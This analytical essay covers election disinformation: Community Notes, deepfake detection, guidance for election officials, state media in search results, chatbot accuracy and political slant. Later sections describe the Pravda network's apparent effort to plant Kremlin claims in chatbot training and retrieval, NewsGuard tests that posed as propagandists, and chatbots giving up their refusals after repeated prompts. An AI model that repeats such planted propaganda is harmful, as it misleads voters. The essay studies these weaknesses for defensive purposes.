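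Wirtschafter and Majumder suggested limiting how old a tweet could be to receive a note, because some volunteers were writing notes on posts that were years old. They also suggested enrolling qualified users by default, requiring less agreement before a note is shown, or letting experienced "super users" overrule others in urgent cases. The last two changes would help with partisan claims but would weaken the requirement for agreement that makes the notes credible to people on both sides.

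By April 2026 Wirtschafter was more worried about relying on volunteers. A company with its own moderators can move them to a crisis, she argued, but it can't control which volunteers turn up to write and rate notes on a given day. The algorithm also requires the same kind of agreement during a war as at any other time. The share of notes that raters found helpful had been falling, which may discourage volunteers. The 2025 analysis *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* found that having a note published makes contributors write more.

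Evidence from earlier crises supports her. *The trust-consensus paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) examined 50 popular posts on X with false or harmful claims about two hurricanes in 2024. Only 10% received a visible note, after a median of 46 hours. Research cited by the Oversight Board found that during that year's riots in Britain, five prominent accounts that pushed false information published 1,060 posts on X, and only one of those posts received a note. These are small samples of especially prominent posts, so they don't represent X as a whole, but prominent falsehoods matter most in a crisis.

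Part of the problem is design. Meta told the Board that it doesn't add posts to its volunteers' queue or mark any as urgent, and that it has no plan for adapting notes in a crisis. It could change both. X has increased its supply of notes another way, by letting AI write them. Eight AI contributors wrote just over half of its visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to figures Mündges cites. AI can write as many notes as are needed in a crisis, but that doesn't help much if the people rating them still can't agree.

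There is still a good case for notes. De la Fuente and colleagues found that people across the political spectrum seem to trust them, partly because a note explains what is wrong and gives its sources. Notes can also cover scams and misleading advertisements that professional fact-checkers would never have time for. They seem to reduce engagement with false information and its spread, according to a 2025 study by Slaughter and colleagues that *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites. This doesn't contradict Wirtschafter and Majumder's finding about engagement, because they looked at authors' later tweets, not at how far the original tweet spread after the note.

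Notes often appear too late. The median delay on X was 15.6 hours in de la Fuente and colleagues' data, and a post usually gets most of its views in the first few hours. Contributors find it hardest to agree on notes about elections. Of the 25 proposed election notes with the most votes, de la Fuente and colleagues judged 11 accurate and necessary, but X had published only two of those.

Notes on Meta's platforms cover even fewer of the claims that professionals check. In September 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked at posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. It found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts and 20.5% of the posts on X. Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and labels twice as many American posts a day as its old fact-checking programme did. Both claims can be true if volunteers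 are adding notes to different posts from the ones fact-checkers choose. In that case, notes are a poor replacement for fact-checkers, whose work they often cite.

The Oversight Board reached a similar view. It thought notes could improve debate without restricting speech, but advised Meta not to introduce them in countries in crisis or protracted conflict. It said Meta should also initially leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks, and should leave out those with repressive governments until it can show that it protects contributors. Before major elections, Meta should hold off on introducing notes where its safeguards are too weak. In September Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries while keeping its fact-checkers for now. In the Board's *Statement on Meta’s Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries* (2026), the co-chairs said some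 of those countries certainly had the risks the Board had warned about, and that Meta had not yet supplied its criteria for expansion.

### Detection and access to data

Moderators need a way to tell whether a post is synthetic. Wirtschafter has called for much more investment in detection tools, which vary greatly in quality, and regrets that some of the better ones aren't public.

False alarms, which complicate deepfake laws, would also be a problem for platforms that acted automatically on a detector's results. Suppose 700 of 10,000 posts are synthetic, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of both synthetic and genuine posts. It would flag 630 of the synthetic posts, but also 930 of the 9,300 genuine ones. About 60% of the flagged posts would be genuine, so automatic labels would discredit more genuine posts than synthetic ones. Checking every flagged post, at five minutes each, would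 take staff 130 hours.

Reducing false alarms would help most. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine posts, it would make 93 such mistakes, and about 87% of the posts it flagged would be synthetic. Until tools are that good in everyday use, platforms should treat a flag as a reason to look more closely. Wirtschafter's 2026 analysis points to a more modest warning, in which moderators flag uncertainty or an unreliable source during a crisis. A platform can truthfully say that nobody has confirmed where a video came from, even if it can't tell whether AI made it.

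Outside researchers need data to check how well any of this works. Wirtschafter favours a legal duty on platforms to provide it, like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, and wants think tanks and civil society groups, as well as universities, to have access. She also sees some promise in simulated platforms, where scholars can run studies without a company's cooperation. Much of the research on community notes concerns X because X publishes its notes and ratings. Meta gave the Oversight Board only summary figures, in confidence. It plans to release data comparable to X's, but in September the Board was still asking it to give researchers access before expanding the programme.

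### What election officials can do

Wirtschafter's main foreign example of preparing voters is Taiwan, which faced a lot of disinformation before its January 2024 election, including deepfakes meant to discredit the candidate who won. In the Brookings interview she praised its large network of fact-checkers, its nationwide awareness campaigns and its efforts to build trust in the media. The election result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that these measures worked, since the candidate might have won without them. Taiwan also built consensus around its approach, which would be much harder in the United States, where fact-checking is a partisan issue.

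The advice that voter education should give has changed. In January 2024 Wirtschafter still listed tips for "glitch analysis", which meant looking for extra fingers, lips out of time with the words, impossible reflections or unnatural pauses. She said then that these signs weren't foolproof and would become less useful as generators improved. Voters who rely on them can also mistake a fake picture for a real one because it has no visible glitches.

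By June she was putting more weight on where content came from. She advised people to look for other sources, check again before believing something, and use a reverse image search to find earlier copies of a picture. Such a search is very good at exposing an old war photograph with a new caption, but much less useful against a newly generated picture, which has no earlier copies. In 2026 she called for more attention to authenticating digital content, which would leave viewers with less checking to do themselves.

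Election officials can help voters check claims about how, when and where to vote by giving them a known place to look up the answers. If a voter gets a call on election day, in what sounds like a local official's voice, saying that her polling station has moved, she can check the county's website or call a number she already knows instead of judging the voice. This is probably Wirtschafter's most practical advice for voters, because it works however good the fake is and doesn't require people to distrust everything they hear. But it covers only facts that officials control, so it would not have helped Slovaks decide whether the Šimečka recording was real.

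Election officials are also targets. In spear phishing, an attacker sends a particular person a message with details that make it believable, such as an invoice that appears to come from a county's real voting-machine supplier. AI makes it easy to tailor such a message to every clerk in a state. Wirtschafter therefore wants election staff to have basic security training. She also warned that people could use AI to overwhelm offices with public-records requests, each worded a little differently so that staff can't answer them all with one reply.

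American election officials now have less federal help in responding to false content. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which advises on the security of election systems, has lost about a third of its workforce. The FBI has closed a task force that shared information about foreign deception with state officials and social media companies. The Brennan Center recommends that states, election officials and researchers coordinate more closely, and that technology companies report regularly on the influence operations they find. A small county office can train its staff and publish reliable voting information, but it can't trace a foreign network of fake accounts by itself.

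## How chatbots and search engines should account for their answers

As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Jessica Brandt and Wirtschafter recorded what Google News returned each day for terms related to the war, and published the results in Brookings' *The surprising performance of Kremlin propaganda on Google News*. For "DPR" and "LPR", the abbreviations for the breakaway regions around Donetsk and Luhansk, Russian state media held the top spot on five days out of seven and one of the top two spots on all seven. Most of these articles came from the state news agency TASS, and some claimed there were hundreds of mass graves of civilians killed by Ukrainians.

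A search for "Donetsk People's Republic" in full returned what looked like a curated page of reliable reporting. Spelling also affected the results. On 22 February, 40% of the top results for "Kiev", the Russian-derived spelling of Ukraine's capital, came from Kremlin outlets, though the share later fell. Brandt and Wirtschafter thought there was a feedback loop in which state outlets repeat a term, people search for it, and the search engine sends them to the outlets that use it most.

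On the day the article came out, Google announced that it was removing Russian state outlets from Google News. For the longer term, Brandt and Wirtschafter suggested a step short of a ban, in which search engines could anticipate the terms people would use in a crisis and direct them to authoritative results. They searched only in English and in the United States, and neither abbreviation was among the most common searches about the war. They had found a real gap but couldn't tell how many readers it affected.

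In *Winning the Web*, Brandt, Schafer and colleagues (2022), including Wirtschafter, studied Chinese state media on a much larger scale. They ran 12 search terms through Google, Bing and YouTube every day for 120 days. The terms concerned Xinjiang, the region where China has interned large numbers of Uyghurs, and the origins of COVID-19. Chinese state media supplied 16% of the 70,042 results. The share was 6% in ordinary web searches, 22% in news searches and 25% on YouTube.

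How often state media appeared depended heavily on the search term. Searches for "Uyghur" returned it 13 times in four months, while searches for "Xinjiang debunked", a phrase that accounts linked to the Chinese state promote, returned it 3,158 times. The team picked the terms for their importance to Beijing, so the 16% figure doesn't describe ordinary searches. The team also didn't measure whether anyone clicked on the results or believed them.

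State outlets have some advantages that require no trickery. They can publish on a subject every day, even when there is no news, and news searches favour recent pages. They also don't need paywalls. Brandt and colleagues could not establish whether the outlets were deliberately exploiting search engines or just publishing a lot.

Some of the propaganda also came from sites with no official connection to China. The *Helsinki Times*, a Finnish outlet that reposts Chinese state articles, appeared in web results for "Xinjiang debunked" on 119 of the 120 days. Counting reposts by 19 such outlets would raise the state media total by nearly 10%. On YouTube, counting influencers with links to Beijing would raise it by 27%.

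The team mostly advised search engines to give readers more information, by labeling state-run sites, linking reposted articles to the original publisher and explaining how they rank state media. Google already warned users when results about breaking news might be unreliable, and the team wanted similar notices for contested topics. It also recommended returning similar results for closely related terms, so that "DPR" and the full name would have produced similar results. That wouldn't do much about "Xinjiang debunked", since people who search for it want a rebuttal and get one, but a label would at least tell them who wrote it.

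### A layer between reader and source

A search page displays the name of each outlet, but a chatbot connected to a search engine combines the pages it retrieves into a single answer, so a claim from TASS can reach the reader in the same tone as one from Reuters. In her April 2026 analysis for Brookings, Wirtschafter called chatbots "new layers in the information ecosystem". She wrote that people increasingly consult them first, although chatbots may struggle to keep up with events as they happen.

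Her example was Grok, which labelled videos of Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, as deepfakes during the Iran war. This caused widespread confusion and fed rumours about where he was. The effect was much like that of the liar's dividend, but the false claim came from a chatbot rather than a politician.

A list of sources might not have helped in that case, because the judgment depended on the footage and there may have been no reliable page to cite. Users needed to know that Grok could not determine whether the video was synthetic. Wirtschafter called for flagging uncertainty and unreliable sources in the context of platforms' moderation, and she did not ask chatbot developers to disclose their sources. Asking them to do so would be a natural extension of her position, given her 2022 work with Brandt.

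According to ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, about 10% of Americans get news from chatbots, but 60% read AI-generated summaries of search results. The summaries reach more people because people see them without asking for them. In a test for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Google showed a summary for all but three queries, while Microsoft's Bing showed one for under half.

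The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. That spring, the company Forum AI had put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

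The 90% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it combines factual errors with bias and poor sourcing, which graders have to judge. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, while more than half failed only on bias or sourcing. An error rate of 36% is still high for a tool that people use to find out about voting, and Grok's was almost 52%.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that people in Britain who used a chatbot came to believe more true information and less misinformation, as much as people who searched the web themselves. This is compatible with Forum AI's findings, because Forum AI graded answers while the British researchers measured what people believed afterwards, and an answer with one mistake can still teach a reader several true things. The British researchers also compared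 chatbots with web search, which has the weaknesses that Brandt and colleagues documented. Their results don't show that chatbots are safe for questions where a single mistake matters, such as the deadline for registering to vote.

### Testing chatbots for political slant

An answer can also be accurate and still favour one side. Brookings' late 2025 study *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with two political quizzes. Five were mainstream (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok), and two came from conservative social media companies (Gab's Arya, and Truth Search from Donald Trump's Truth Social).

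On the Political Compass Test, respondents rate how far they agree with 62 statements and receive separate scores for economic and social views. The Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz has 16 questions and sorts people into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The researchers asked each question in three new chats and entered the most frequent answer. If all three answers differed, they used the middle one. When a chatbot refused, they repeated the instruction to choose an option, up to five times. They then compared the scores with results the researcher David Rozado published in 2024.

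Most of the mainstream chatbots still leaned left, and the researchers found no sign that companies had moved them to the right to please the Trump administration. The exception was Grok, which moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass Test, although the Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal".

The study also describes how quickly a chatbot's owner can change its answers. In July 2025 Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day a new version named low fertility rates instead. The quiz results suggest that changing particular answers is much easier than giving a model a consistent political outlook.

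Arya was the most conservative chatbot on both quizzes. It rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave both parties 50 or declined to answer. But its answers to 34 of the 80 questions (42.5%) varied between runs, and it sometimes garbled the options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". The researchers acknowledge that taking the most frequent answer hides this instability. A user who asks Arya once may get a different opinion from the one the study reports.

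### What a list of sources can hide

Truth Search cited the same few conservative outlets for every question, yet it scored left of centre on both scales of the Political Compass Test, and Pew's quiz placed it in the "outsider left". This is the most useful result for anyone who wants chatbots to disclose their sources.

This is probably because Truth Search runs on Perplexity, an AI search service that draws on a wide range of websites. Truth Social seems to have changed which sources the chatbot cites without changing much else. Many of the citations had little to do with the question. When the researchers asked about public funding for broadcasters, only one of the cited articles was about public broadcasting. Others were about education, the Chinese Communist Party and a Trump appearance at the United Nations.

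A reader who judged Truth Search by its citations would therefore have been wrong about its politics. A chatbot's answer depends on its training as well as on any pages it retrieves, and a list of links doesn't show how much each contributed. Linking each factual claim to the passage cited for it would be more informative, because readers could check whether the passage supports the claim. An outside tester with enough access could also remove a source, ask the question again and see whether the answer changed.

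The quiz questions asked for opinions, so citations may have had less to do with the answers than they would for a question about who won a debate or what a bill contains. The result shows that a source list can mislead, but source lists are still useful because readers can't begin to check an answer without one. In Swissinfo's *How Google’s AI-generated overviews shape Swiss democracy*, a representative of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch CH argues that the public needs to know how these summaries are generated, which goes further than asking for links.

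### Remedies for slant, and objections to them

The Brookings researchers recommended that companies be open about their models' limits and test their political safeguards thoroughly before release. They wanted the same testing before a company builds a model into another product or a government buys one. These safeguards often failed in the researchers' own tests, where most chatbots at first declined to take sides but gave in after one or two more requests. Gemini consistently refused, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the version before it.

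They also wanted more varied human raters. Developers commonly have people score a model's answers during training, then adjust the model to produce more of what those people prefer. If most raters share a political outlook, its answers may reflect that outlook. Recruiting raters with different politics and from different places should help, but it can't remove slant from the text the model learned from, much of which comes from Reddit and Wikipedia.

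Finally, they recommended a shared standard for measuring political bias that outside evaluators could use. They knew of no such industry-wide benchmark, and most independent researchers relied on quizzes like theirs.

Quizzes are a weak foundation for a standard. The Brookings team borrowed the wording of its prompts from Rozado's earlier work, but Rozado (2025) argues in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that such tests have biases of their own and that ordinary users don't make a chatbot choose from a fixed set of answers. The Brookings researchers largely conceded this, but argued that quizzes provide some signal about a model's values and that using the same prompts let them compare their results with earlier ones.

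Other ways of measuring slant have produced different results. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, people judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. Forum AI found in 2026 that Grok's biased answers mainly favoured the right. In a *Washington Post* analysis that summer, Grok gave more right-leaning responses than the other chatbots but presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. Even Arya frequently gave left-leaning answers.

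Grok's makers changed it several times over this period, so some of the disagreement may reflect real changes in the chatbot. But Arya's results suggest another possible explanation. Its developers may have trained it to choose conservative options on a quiz without changing the arguments it makes when writing freely. If so, a company could pass a quiz-based standard and still sell a slanted chatbot.

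In October 2025, OpenAI published its own method, which tested ChatGPT on 500 prompts instead of a quiz because, it said, quiz questions rarely resemble what people ask. That is a better starting point, but the Brookings researchers objected that OpenAI gave little detail about how it wrote the prompts and no way for others to reproduce the work. They made a similar complaint about Anthropic's evaluation.

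Full publication could let developers train their models to do well on the published questions. An independent evaluator could avoid this by publishing its method and some examples, while keeping a set of questions private and changing them regularly.

A more basic objection is that there is no neutral position to measure against. Fisher, Appel and colleagues, in *Toward Political Neutrality in AI*, agree that nobody can build a model without biased human input, but argue that neutrality can be a matter of degree. A chatbot can decline a question, set out all the reasonable views or tell the user that an answer isn't neutral. The Brookings researchers took the same position. They were also wary of politicians who ask for neutrality, because a Trump administration order requiring "ideological neutrality" in the AI the government buys lists systemic racism and unconscious bias as examples of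 ideology.

Each of these techniques has a drawback. A chatbot that refuses every political question can't help a voter understand a ballot measure, and giving every side equal space can make a false claim look respectable. The standard would have to treat "Which party should I vote for?" differently from "Did this candidate vote for the bill?"

Testing before release also isn't enough, because chatbots keep changing. Researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) point out that two people can get different answers to the same question, and that scholars usually can't recover the answers a chatbot gave voters in the past. Someone has to collect them at the time. Fortune (2025) describes how a team at MIT did this during the 2024 presidential campaign, putting 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day and gathering more than 16 million responses. The traits that the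 models associated with the candidates shifted over time, which a single test would have missed.

### Planted propaganda

Readers most need to know where an answer came from when someone has planted the source. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish Kremlin claims in many languages and attract few human readers. One theory is that its operators write mainly to get chatbots to absorb and repeat the claims. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's falsehoods in 33% of its tests.

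NewsGuard asked the chatbots about falsehoods the Pravda network was known to have spread, in some cases posing as a user who wanted to produce propaganda. That is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would run into the claims. The 33% is also easy to confuse with a figure from later NewsGuard tests, which were not limited to the Pravda network. Immo Invest's *Chatbots every third answer is wrong* (2025) reports that chatbots spread false information in about 35% of those tests on current news topics, almost double the rate a year earlier.

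Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a much smaller problem in an August 2025 study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. The four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and cited Pravda sites in 8%, usually with a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. They concluded that data voids explained these cases better than successful manipulation of the models.

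Developers need to keep the network's pages out of training data if propagandists are corrupting the models, but if data voids are the cause, developers need to recognise when reliable pages are scarce and tell the user. Brandt and colleagues found such a void in 2022 around "EVALI virologist", a phrase built on Chinese state media's attempts to tie a lung illness caused by vaping to American biological research. Reliable outlets had little reason to use those words together, so almost nothing competed with the state's version. The researchers proposed a notice for poor search results, which would suit a chatbot equally well.

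By the summer of 2026, AI search summaries showed signs of improvement. NPR tested how they handled foreign propaganda and found that they did surprisingly well. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries that had gone wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Withholding a summary is a sensible response to a data void, but Bing did so only after journalists had found the failures. Microsoft also said that its answers were grounded in search results and that it encourages users to review the sources. Many users won't, because people are less likely to click on links when a search gives them an AI summary, according to the Brookings study of chatbots.

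Even users who check a chatbot's sources can be fooled if a respectable outlet has published the propaganda. If a chatbot cited a *Helsinki Times* article on Xinjiang, the reader would see a real Finnish publication and have no reason to suspect that the article came from Chinese state media. The news stories that Iranian operatives wrote with ChatGPT would be even harder to recognise as propaganda.

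The 2022 recommendation to trace an article to its original publisher and show that name still makes sense for reposted state media. Software can often do this by matching headlines, as Brandt and colleagues did. Matching doesn't work for the Iranian stories, which had no earlier publisher. Brandt and colleagues also wanted search companies to share information about common weaknesses, and AI developers would need to take part. If OpenAI passed on the titles of planted stories, Google and Microsoft could label those stories or keep them out of their summaries.
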